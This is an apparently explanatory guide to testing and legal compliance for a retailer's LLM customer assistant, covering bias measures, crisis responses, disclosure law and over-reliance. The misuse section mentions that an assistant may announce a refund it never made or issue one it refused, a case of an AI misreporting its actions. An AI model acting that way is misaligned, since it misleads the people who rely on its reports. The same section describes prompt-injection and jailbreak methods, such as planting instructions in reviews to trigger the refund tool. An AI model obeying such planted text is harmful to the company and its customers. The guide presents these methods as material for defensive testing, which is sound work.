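Researchers have published many datasets and scores for demeaning and stereotyping output, but these may not fit a developer's system. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people whose job was to evaluate LLM systems for such harms. All 12 had at some point decided against a public measure because it did not fit their system well enough. No more than one or two of them had used any given measure.

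Many of the complaints were about whether the measures worked. One interviewee looked into a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate-speech detection and found that many samples merely contained words about gender. Others kept finding mislabelled examples. Half of the interviewees were uncomfortable using any public benchmark, because a model may have seen the test questions in training and few developers disclose their training data.

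Some measures gave results that nobody could use. One interviewee described getting a number and then having to ask, "when will this number become problematic?" Several interviewees gave low priority to harms they had no remedy in mind for. That saves time, but a company may then never learn about a problem it could have solved later. Another interviewee said their organisation wanted a short list of "the 30 cases that should not fail if we change anything", which is hard to extract from a large benchmark.

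Even useful measures went unused because of licences, promises to keep customer data private, or a lack of time to search for them. Many interviewees built their own tests from company data instead.

The study can't show how common these problems are. Half the interviewees worked for big technology companies, and of the 73 practitioners the researchers emailed cold, only one took part. People who had struggled with the measures were probably more likely to volunteer. The interviews date from the summer of 2024, but the objections concern how well a measure fits a product, which newer models don't improve. For the retailer, a few dozen exchanges based on its own customers' messages, with clear notes on what would count as demeaning, would probably be more useful than a high score on a well-known benchmark.

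### Ordinary users in distress

A harmful answer can also reach someone who means no harm but is in serious trouble. People now take such troubles to general-purpose AI. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other mental health help, including almost half of those with severe psychological distress.

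The latest published figures on suicide are from October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users each week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If about 0.15% of users still have such conversations, that is over 1.3 million people a week.

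OpenAI warns that these estimates may change significantly. Because such cases are so rare, a small difference in how a company detects them has a large effect on the total. A detector sensitive enough to find most real cases will also flag some people who are in no danger.

The equivalent rate for a furniture shop is unknown but surely much lower. Even at a hundredth of ChatGPT's rate, though, the retailer's assistant would have about eight such conversations a year if it served 10,000 people a week. That is enough to justify a test, because one bad answer could do serious harm.

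Anthropic and OpenAI broadly agree that a suitable answer responds with care, withholds harmful details and points the person towards human help, such as a helpline, a mental health professional, or a trusted friend or relative. Anthropic also tests whether the model asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing. The helpline has to be one the person can call, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. IMDA says that a travel chatbot may reasonably decline to give emotional support, and the same applies to a shop's chatbot. Either can still give a phone number when it declines to act as a counsellor, so that the person knows where to find help.

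*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to resources. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) describes a study by the AI company Scale AI in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised a crisis but made no referral in about 35% of test conversations (not 35% of chatbots, as the headline states). Voss adds that the failure was most pronounced in longer exchanges, where models tended to offer sympathy instead of a referral. A grader who scores answers for warmth would miss this failure, so "names a suitable source of help" should be a separate item on the marking scheme.

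Anthropic's results from December 2025 also show why tests need more than one message. Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk, but in only 86% of longer scenarios. In 2026, Transluce ran a larger independent test with over 50,000 simulated conversations and 77 model variants. It found that newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as stories and role-play about suicide.

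OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request may look ordinary on its own but worrying after earlier signs of distress, sometimes from a separate conversation. The retailer's test set should include messages such as "Please cancel the bed, I won't be needing it", which may come from someone who is moving house or planning to die. The messages before it may show which. The set should also include a customer who writes that the delivery delay "is killing me", to check that the assistant doesn't misread an everyday phrase and reply with a suicide helpline.

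The retailer should not write the reference answers alone. Even the clinicians who graded responses for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so a pass mark that assumes a single correct answer would be unrealistic. A few requirements are less disputable, including that the answer never encourages self-harm and always offers a way to reach a person. Lawsuits over ChatGPT and users' mental health, which a California court has combined into one proceeding, give companies another reason to keep records of these tests.

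### Three kinds of misuser

A user seeking harmful help wants the application to explain something dangerous or illegal, or to produce material such as scam messages. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use the term "jailbreaking" for getting a model to break its safety rules in this way. The retailer can test for this by combining its existing openly malicious prompts with known techniques for getting around refusals.

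General safety tests may miss attempts to embarrass or cheat the company. For example, a customer may talk the assistant into an undeserved refund without typing an offensive or dangerous word. To test for this, staff should pose as dishonest customers with dummy orders, then check the payment records. The assistant's replies are poor evidence because it might refuse a refund but issue it anyway, or announce one it never made.

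An outsider can attack an application without using it, by planting instructions in material the model reads. The user who triggers the attack is innocent and may not notice anything.

Insiders with privileged access are also a danger. Test prompts will not reveal an employee who misuses the logs, so this risk has to be managed mostly through access controls and audit logs.

IMDA separates the goal of a prompt attack from its technique, the way of asking that is meant to get past the protections. Pairing each goal with many techniques makes the test stronger. The usual metric is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the goal. Testers should also check that the application still does its normal job while under attack, since an assistant that stops serving customers has also failed.

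An attack that rarely works is still a risk because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attackers also learn from each reply. Red teaming, in which people or programs try to make an application fail and adapt as they go, imitates this better than a fixed list of test prompts. For refunds, the retailer should treat any attack that can be repeated successfully as serious.

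Providers' own filters mostly screen for dangerous or abusive content. Even good ones may not help with the retailer's refund problem, because a polite lie about a damaged lamp is neither dangerous nor abusive.

### Why tools and private data raise the stakes

A model receives its standing instructions, the user's message and any documents it has looked up as one long text, and it can't reliably separate the instructions it should follow from the rest. If the application can read private records, a successful attack can expose other people's information. Tools increase the risk because the application uses them with the company's permissions. An attacker who controls the application's actions can use those permissions without breaking into an account.

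IMDA recommends testing for planted instructions by listing every outside source the application reads and placing test documents with embedded instructions among them. Testers then make ordinary requests that cause the application to read those documents. The retailer's list might include customers' delivery notes, product reviews and files from suppliers. A tester can begin by planting a harmless instruction, such as to end the answer with a nonsense word, and then ask a normal question about an order. If the word appears, the assistant has treated information as a command. Later rounds can check whether planted text can trigger the refund tool on a dummy account.

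These tests need to be separate from those for hostile users. A filter that works well on customers' messages may do nothing here, because the customer's message is innocent. Microsoft's public BIPIA benchmark also combines innocent requests with planted instructions, and a deployer can borrow from it. IMDA says such testing cannot replace a wider security review, since an attacker may find an ordinary software flaw easier to exploit.

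### Testing for data leakage

Leakage means that the application reveals information to someone who should not have it, so whether a disclosure counts as leakage depends on who is asking. For example, the assistant should tell customers their own delivery address but never anyone else's.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang stress that testers must specify where the data is stored. A model may repeat its training data, but an application can also leak data from its document store, logs, saved memories or tool results. Protecting one of these may not protect another. For the retailer, the order lookup deserves the most attention, because the assistant uses it all day and it holds names and addresses.

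A simple test for leakage uses two dummy customers. The tester puts a unique made-up phrase (a canary phrase) in the second customer's order record, then signs in as the first customer and tries to retrieve that order. The tester can ask directly in some attempts and pretend to be a partner who is collecting the sofa in others. Searching the answers for the phrase will find any word-for-word leak. This makes leakage easier to measure than stereotyping. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees likewise reported no such trouble measuring things that a tester can observe directly, such as whether a system generates phone numbers.

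IMDA suggests aiming most prompts at specific records like this and including a few general ones, such as a request for any credit card number, to see whether the application invents private details. It separates the disclosure rate, the share of attempts that reveal sensitive data, from the compliance rate, the share in which the application tries to help. An assistant that agrees to give out a stranger's address but gets it wrong hasn't leaked anything yet, but the retailer shouldn't rely on it getting the next one wrong. The test also needs requests that the assistant should fulfil, such as customers asking for the delivery address on their own orders, because an assistant that refuses these is useless to them.

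Testers should repeat these tests in every language that customers use. In Singapore's pilot, the testing firm Vulcan examined the manufacturer's knowledge bot and found that protections that worked in English could fail in Chinese. It also found that letting the bot search company documents made its answers more relevant but increased the amount of information it could leak.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise developers to assume that outsiders may recover the system prompt, so the retailer should also read it line by line and ask what a stranger could do with each instruction. Advice about tone would be harmless, but the retailer should remove any password or list of the signs that trigger a fraud check, however well the assistant does in the leakage tests.

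## Finding out what the law requires

The retailer can accept most of the failures described so far, such as an assistant that turns away a few honest customers, if fixing them would cost more than it is worth. It must meet a legal duty regardless. If the law requires a notice that customers are talking to a machine, the retailer can't drop the notice because the chat feels friendlier without it. The threshold for a legal duty is therefore a hard gate, which allows no known failure.

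Some laws leave room to argue about how much effort is enough. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required chatbot operators to make reasonable efforts to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, according to Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations*. An operator that made no effort would break that law, though missing one message would not necessarily be a violation.

Compliance also calls for different safeguards. A filter checks the text of a question or an answer, but many legal duties concern a notice, a record or a person who can overrule a decision. An assistant could answer every question correctly and still break the law because nobody told customers that it was a machine. A filter can even hinder compliance. If it blocks a message about suicide, the customer may see only an error instead of the helpline that a crisis procedure would have offered.

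A few legal duties do call for filters. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems built for other purposes if they could foreseeably produce either and lack reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which introduced the ban, lists content filters among the measures that can count as safeguards. The retailer's assistant produces only text, so the ban doesn't affect it. If the retailer let customers upload a photograph of their living room to see a new sofa in it, it would have to consider whether the tool could make sexual images of people in the photograph.

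### Six questions for finding the duties

A company can find most of its duties by answering these questions in order:

1. **Where are the users?** This often matters more than where the company is. California's law on companion chatbots covers any operator that offers one to Californians, as Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains. The EU's AI Act can cover a foreign company if people in the EU use its system's output.
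2. **Are any of them minors?** What counts is who is likely to use the application, whatever audience the company had in mind.
3. **What sector is the company in?** Banks, insurers and hospitals have regulators of their own. The model provider's terms may add further duties, as Anthropic's do for medical, legal and investment advice.
4. **Does the application decide about people?** Choosing job applicants or granting credit brings much heavier duties than answering questions.
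5. **What personal data does it hold?** The answer should include chat logs and anything that the application can look up.
6. **What does the marketing promise?** A false claim about safety or accuracy can bring a lawsuit even where no law mentions AI.

Suppose the retailer delivers in France and California. Its assistant is open to anyone, so some teenagers will use it. No regulator deals specifically with AI in furniture shops. The assistant decides on small refunds and can see names, addresses and orders. The retailer promises "accurate answers, day and night" on its website. These facts give a lawyer enough to work with, and discussing them will cost much less than asking whether the assistant is "compliant".

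### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has required chatbots to tell people they are dealing with AI. In its *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the European Commission sets four conditions for this duty. The system must count as AI, allow a genuine two-way exchange, communicate directly instead of through a human, and interact with people, not only with other machines. The retailer's assistant meets all four.

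The Act places this duty on the "provider", which it defines as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. The system here is the whole chatbot. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of an organisation that builds a chatbot in-house for its own use. The retailer is therefore the provider of its assistant, even though another company made the base model, and must inform its customers itself. If it had bought a finished chatbot and used it unmodified, the vendor would normally have had to build in the notice.

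Customers must get the information clearly, no later than their first interaction, and in a form that people with disabilities can use. If children may use the chatbot, they must be able to understand the notice too. The Commission applies this to systems open to the general public, even those not aimed at children. It lets the company choose how to give the notice. The retailer could sensibly put a short line above the text box, which screen readers can read aloud, whereas a sentence in the terms and conditions would hardly count as clear.

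The Act makes an exception if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person that the system is AI. The Commission wants companies to read this exception narrowly. The retailer shouldn't rely on it, because a fluent assistant with a human first name could pass for an employee.

The assistant passes larger refunds to staff, so the duty may not apply to every message. If an employee properly reviews an AI draft and sends it as the person handling the conversation, the customer is dealing with the employee and the duty doesn't apply. The duty still applies if an employee could step in but doesn't. When a chat moves between the assistant and staff, the customer should be able to see which of them is writing each message.

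The duty goes further for AI agents, which must disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for. If the retailer let its assistant email couriers about lost parcels, the assistant would need to disclose both in those emails.

The internal summariser may also be covered, since employees count as people and a single request and reply can count as an interaction. Labelling it "AI summariser" on the screen would meet the disclosure requirement if it applies.

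Compliance with this duty is easier to test than bias. A tester opens the chat on the website and in the app, in each language, as both a new and a returning customer, and checks that the notice appears before the first answer. If the notice is missing even once, the test fails.

Article 50 also requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. Systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. A visible notice doesn't meet this duty. A company that rents its model may be unable to add a hidden mark to text, so the Commission encourages makers of base models to build marking in. The retailer should ask its model provider in writing whether the text carries such a mark. It should also check the exceptions, which include short sequences of characters and some business-to-business uses.

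National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with some allowance for smaller companies. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the authority under Article 85. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, includes the text of that article. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. An application that meets Article 50 can still be unlawful in other respects.

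### Applications that decide about people

Apart from its bans, the AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. Handling refunds is not among the examples, but the retailer's assistant could become high-risk if it began assessing which customers may pay for a sofa in instalments, because that is a form of credit scoring. The summariser could too, if the personnel department used it to rank job applicants.

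The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late, so older guides give the wrong dates. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, when European Parliament Research last updated its timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Companies preparing early therefore have few official standards to work towards.

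A high-risk system already in use on the relevant date is generally exempt from the new rules until its design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Relying on the exemption is risky for companies because LLM applications change often, and replacing the base model might well count as a significant change.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what the company using a high-risk system must do. In practice, the main duties are:

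- Follow the instructions that come with the system.
- Assign trained people with the authority to oversee it.
- Keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Stop using the system and alert the authorities if it appears to present a serious enough risk.
- Report serious incidents immediately.
- Tell workers before using the system in the workplace, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.

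Article 86 of the Act also lets people who suffer a significant adverse decision ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant could reasonably expect more than "the system gave you a low score". The employer would need to record what the system recommended, what the reviewer did with the recommendation and why at the time of the decision, because it can't reconstruct this from a filter's output months later.

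A company that builds a high-risk tool under its own name would also have the Act's provider duties. These include looking for and correcting biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, so the parity tests described earlier would no longer be optional.

### Personal data

Data protection law applies whether or not an application is high-risk. The main EU law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its main duties fall on the company that decides why and how to use the data, which for the assistant is the retailer. A model provider that handles the data on the retailer's behalf also has duties, and needs a contract that limits what it may do. The retailer would also have to check the separate rights that Californian customers have under state law.

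Under the GDPR, the retailer needs a legal ground for using customers' data. It must also collect no more than it needs, keep the data secure, delete it in time, and respond to customers who ask to see or erase it. Several safeguards follow from this:

- The contract should settle whether the model provider may store chats or train on them.
- The order lookup should return only what the answer needs. A question about a delivery date doesn't require the customer's full purchase history.
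- Redaction should remove card numbers before a message reaches the model.
- Logs should have a deletion date.
- Staff should be able to find all of one customer's chats, because a request for personal data can cover those too.

Some of these duties conflict. Logs help the retailer investigate a disputed refund, but they also accumulate names, addresses and complaints. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies only to high-risk systems, and data protection law can override it. The retailer has to choose how long to keep its logs, perhaps for as long as customers usually take to dispute a refund, and be able to justify that choice.

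If a use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk, the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks and how the company will reduce them. When deployers of a high-risk AI system carry one out, they must use the information the system's maker supplies. The screening described earlier would provide much of the material, but it can't replace the assessment, because the assessment covers people's rights rather than the company's losses.

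To test whether an application treats ethnic or religious groups differently, a tester may need to know who belongs to each group, which is information the GDPR specially protects. The AI Act originally let the makers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The 2026 amendments extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. The retailer would still struggle to use it, because the data must be strictly necessary and the retailer can test for bias against broken English without learning anyone's ethnicity, by rewriting the same requests in broken English.

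### Companion chatbots in the United States

No federal law in the United States specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children, according to *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is campaigning for such a law. Some states have passed their own laws, mostly aimed at companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* lists 11 states with such laws by mid-2026.

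California's law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), are that operators disclose that the chatbot is not human, have a procedure for mental health crises and give minors extra protection, such as blocking sexual content and enforcing breaks. Annual reporting begins in July 2027. People who are harmed can sue the operator themselves, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* identifies these lawsuits as a potential source of large damages claims. In New York, by contrast, the attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

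Similar laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington's law also restricts the tactics a chatbot may use to keep minors engaged, such as asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them (IAPP, *A view from DC*). MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that New York and Washington require chatbots to remind users every three hours in long conversations that they are talking to AI. A single notice at the start would satisfy the EU's rule but not the rules in these two states.

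SB 243 doesn't cover bots that a company uses only for customer service, so it doesn't apply to the retailer's assistant as long as the assistant does only that job. That could change if the marketing team gave the assistant a personality, let it remember customers and encouraged them to come back and chat. Other states' laws may cover different kinds of bots. Gluck (2026) finds in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that even the three West Coast laws differ in scope, requirements and enforcement. If the retailer started delivering to Connecticut, it would have to check whether that state's definition of a chatbot includes its assistant.

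The retailer's tests for users in distress already cover most of what a crisis procedure needs, but someone also has to keep the phone numbers up to date. Adopting a basic procedure everywhere would probably take less work than finding out which states require one.

Companies that license a finished chatbot have less control over it, and Orrick warns that they may not be able to see everything it can do. Before signing, they should ask the vendor what happens when a user mentions suicide, and then test the chatbot to check the answer.

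The table sets out the main duties, with who bears each one and what would meet it.

| Duty | Who bears it | Applies from | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI (EU) | The company that puts the chatbot into service under its own name | 2 August 2026 | A clear notice before the first answer, in every channel |
| Mark generated content so that software can detect it (EU) | The same company | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Marking built into the model, which the model provider confirms in writing |
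| Oversee a high-risk system and inform the people affected (EU) | The company that uses the system | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Trained reviewers who can overrule it, logs, notices and an incident procedure |
| Protect personal data (EU) | Mainly the company that decides why and how to use the data | Already in force | Contracts, limits on lookups, redaction and deletion dates |
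| Disclose AI, respond to crises and protect minors (California) | The operator of a companion chatbot | 1 January 2026 | Notices, a crisis procedure, limits on sexual content and enforced breaks |
| Similar duties, with limits on engagement techniques (Washington) | The operator of a companion chatbot | 1 January 2027 | The same, plus repeated reminders and a review of how the product keeps minors engaged |

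### Liability without an AI law

A company can be liable for what its chatbot tells people even if no law mentions chatbots. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before a tribunal in British Columbia, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could book at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline did not allow claims after travel, and it refused to pay.

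Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, including the chatbot's answers. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the information accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

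The case was a small claim, and the decision doesn't bind courts in France or California. But its reasoning is a good guide for deployers because it depends on ordinary ideas about careless statements, not on how the chatbot worked. A link to the returns policy or a line saying "AI can make mistakes" may not be enough to protect a company if its assistant confidently states an invented rule. Records of testing matter more because they are evidence that the company took care. Under the same reasoning, someone who tricks a bot into offering a car for a dollar has a weaker case, because they can hardly claim to have reasonably relied on the offer.

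Other lawsuits concern what companies claim about their AI. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main allegation is that the company made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents, while its products were harmful. The states allege that ChatGPT assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June.

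California's attorney general followed in November with a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

These are all allegations, not findings. Evidence from outside the courts is mixed. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites an October 2026 review in which the non-profit Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a helpline or professional. But in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 improved sharply on mental health during 2025. Better performance would help OpenAI argue that it takes safety seriously, but it wouldn't show that the company's earlier claims were true.

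Much of the case against OpenAI concerns decisions that a furniture shop renting a model doesn't make. The states object to how quickly the company released new models, to its unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and to the behaviour of autonomous agents.

The allegations about marketing apply much more easily to small companies. The states argue that OpenAI falsely presented its product as "trustworthy and reliable", and a company of any size can make the same kind of claim in one line on its website. The retailer promises "accurate answers, day and night", although its own tests may have shown the assistant inventing returns rules. The retailer should compare each public claim with the test results and remove any that the results don't support. "Answers common questions about orders and returns" would be safer and would tell customers more.

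Age limits need the same check. The states cite the 12+ and 13+ ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app as part of a false appearance of safety. A deployer that states a minimum age should know what it does when a younger child uses the application, and what happens to that child's data.

### Guidance for banks in Singapore and the United States

Regulated companies may also have guidance from their own sector. One of the most detailed examples is the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025). Ten banks contributed, drawing on more than 30 uses of generative AI. The handbook is an industry effort supported by the regulator, and it is not binding. Its cover is dated May 2025, but Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* gives the publication date as 24 March 2026.

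The association sorts the banks' uses into seven categories, such as coding, translation and summarising documents. It matches each category to its common risks and each risk to suitable controls. The nine groups of controls include staff training, human review, user feedback, adversarial testing and telling users about the AI. Filtering is another, and the association rates it among the less complex to put in place.

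Sorting by task has the same weakness here as in Microsoft's list of concerns. The association partly makes up for this by telling banks to consider how risky the use is, whether clients deal with the system directly, and how complex and predictable the technology is. A simple internal tool may need only a few cheap controls, while a complex tool for clients may need all of them, including further training of the model. The association adds that a bank should not run an application it can't afford to run responsibly.

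The handbook is less helpful for the hardest applications. Its two worked examples cover summarising documents and writing code, which are mostly jobs for staff, so a bank planning a chatbot for customers has no full example to follow. The association also leaves data leakage and control over outside suppliers to other committees. These may be the most serious risks for a bank that rents a model and connects it to customers' accounts.

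US bank regulators, by contrast, have excluded generative AI and AI agents from their guidance on model risk because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the guidance, SR 26-2, in April 2026 to replace their earlier guidance on the models that banks use for tasks such as credit decisions and fraud detection. The agencies still expect a bank's own risk management to determine suitable controls for whatever the guidance doesn't cover. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, quotes the relevant passage and warns banks against treating the omission as permission to do nothing. Other rules on what banks do with AI's output still apply.

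The article also argues that traditional validation before release is "nearly impossible" for such tools, because vendors keep updating the models and staff keep finding new uses. That is a good reason to repeat tests after each update, but a bank can still find out before launch whether its chatbot invents an interest rate or shows one customer another's balance. A US bank could start with the list of controls in the Singapore handbook if it adds its own controls for data leakage and suppliers.

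## Judging user trust, interaction quality and brand risk

The retailer has to set its own limits on how often its assistant may get a delivery date wrong, how many customers it may turn away and how foolish it may look, since no law sets them. It also has to choose its measurements carefully, because the most obvious one, a customer satisfaction survey, can reward the wrong behaviour.

People can trust an unreliable assistant or distrust a reliable one, so high trust in a survey may mean that the assistant is good or merely that it is persuasive. The retailer should aim for customers to rely on the assistant as much as the quality of its answers justifies, which requires measuring answer quality and customer reliance separately.

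### Too much trust and too little

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI predictions and under-reliance as rejecting correct ones. It adds that under-reliance can do as much harm, although researchers have studied it less.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people notice that an assistant is unreliable. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 hard questions on science, logic and probability. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an LLM instructed to argue for a particular answer. The LLM argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the fifth measured how much the student still relied on it. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The second experiment was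 the same but left out this feedback.

Across the experiments, people who got feedback followed a model with a perfect record 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38% of the time, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. People trusted the model from the start, didn't trust it more as it proved reliable, and stopped trusting it only when they saw it fail.

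A furniture shop's customers are mostly like the people without feedback. A customer who is wrongly told that they can return a sofa finds out weeks later, when the shop refuses to take it back. The exact percentages probably don't apply to the shop, since the questions were deliberately difficult and the LLM was trying to persuade. But the shop can't count on customers to learn from experience which of the assistant's answers are unreliable.

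People who use a company's own assistant also have little reason to be on guard. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out that these users are trying to finish a task, not to judge the assistant's accuracy. Their review separates three things that studies often treat as one: whether users suspect that an answer may be wrong, whether they check it, and whether it affects what they do. A customer can doubt an answer and still act on it because checking is too much trouble. Nearly all the studies reviewed measured the effect on people's actions, but fewer measured suspicion or checking directly, and few involved a real company's assistant.

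Improving the model doesn't necessarily solve this. In one medical study that Blanchard and colleagues cite, members of the public used leading models to work out what condition a patient had and what to do about it. They did worse than the models alone, and no better than people who used their usual resources.

Over-reliance can also be emotional. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that people may depend too much on LLMs for emotional support, relationship advice or companionship. Accuracy tests can't detect this, because every sentence in such a conversation might be true. The risk is small for an assistant that tracks parcels, but if the marketing team gave it a personality, the retailer should test some long conversations with a lonely customer to check that the assistant doesn't encourage the customer to depend on it.

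Too little trust also causes problems. A customer who has seen the assistant make one mistake may ignore its correct answers, ring the shop about everything or give up on a refund the shop owes them. Jones and colleagues found that reliance fell once people saw errors. Evidence about whether customers abandon an assistant is weaker, because researchers often ask people only whether they would use it again.

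### Measuring reliance

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a direct way to measure over-reliance. The researchers planted plausible errors in an LLM's answers, gave participants access to a search engine as well, and measured how much of the false information ended up in the participants' finished work.

The retailer could run a small version with volunteers and dummy orders. Suppose that volunteers get 200 answers about returns, 20 of which contain a planted error, and then decide what to do with each item. The retailer repeats this with new volunteers and a general warning that the assistant can make mistakes, and again with a link to the relevant rule in place of the warning. These are invented results:

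| Version | Right answers that volunteers acted on | Wrong answers that volunteers acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 171 of 180 (95%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| General warning | 153 of 180 (85%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Link to the relevant rule | 171 of 180 (95%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

The warning lowers trust in all answers, right or wrong. With it, volunteers accept 18 fewer right answers and one fewer wrong answer, and a difference of one could easily be chance. The link halves over-reliance without making volunteers accept fewer right answers, because it lets them check.

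Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. A standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Another measure made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of particular false claims. Citing sources and telling people which kinds of question the system tends to get wrong both worked better.

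Explanations make people more likely to accept an answer whether it is right or wrong, possibly because an explained answer feels complete. *Is That Clear?* (2026) adds that measures that make users stop and think can reduce over-reliance, even though users rate them less favourably. A retailer that chooses between designs by customer rating could therefore reject the one that best protects customers from over-reliance.

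### Three tests for false answers

The retailer has to know how often the assistant is wrong before it can judge how much trust the assistant deserves. IMDA describes three kinds of test, and an application that answers questions from company documents needs all three.

The most direct test is to compare the application's answers with known correct ones. Staff write down questions that customers often ask and questions where a mistake would be serious, then agree on the right answer to each. A program can mark yes-or-no answers by exact match. Longer answers are harder to mark, because a program that counts shared words would mark "couch" wrong if the expected answer was "sofa". A second LLM can compare meanings instead, while staff check a sample of its marks.

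A long answer can also be partly right, so IMDA suggests splitting it into separate claims. Suppose the full answer to "Can I return my sofa?" contains five claims: the customer has 30 days, must keep the packaging, pays for collection, gets the refund within a week, and can't return a made-to-order sofa. The assistant gets the 30 days, the packaging and the refund right, says that collection is free, and leaves out made-to-order sofas. Two measures describe the result:

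- Precision is the share of the assistant's claims that are correct, here three of four, or 75%.
- Completeness is the share of the expected claims that the assistant gave correctly, here three of five, or 60%.

IMDA suggests that a question-answering application might put precision first, since users can ask again if something is missing. That works only if users know something is missing. A customer who has just ordered a made-to-order sofa has no reason to ask about an exception they have never heard of, so the retailer should require complete answers about any rule that could cost the customer money.

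When testers have no correct answer to compare with, they can check the assistant's answer against the documents it was supposed to use. An answer is grounded if those documents support every claim in it. This test suits retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) applications, which look up relevant passages and give them to the model along with the user's question. If an answer is ungrounded or wrong, the tester should check which passages the application retrieved. If they were the wrong ones, the search needs fixing. Otherwise, the model misread or ignored them.

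An answer can be fully grounded in the retailer's documents and still be false, for example if the returns page gives last year's rules, so somebody has to keep the documents current. For the internal summariser, the retailer also needs to check length, because a "summary" that copied the whole document would get full marks for both grounding and completeness.

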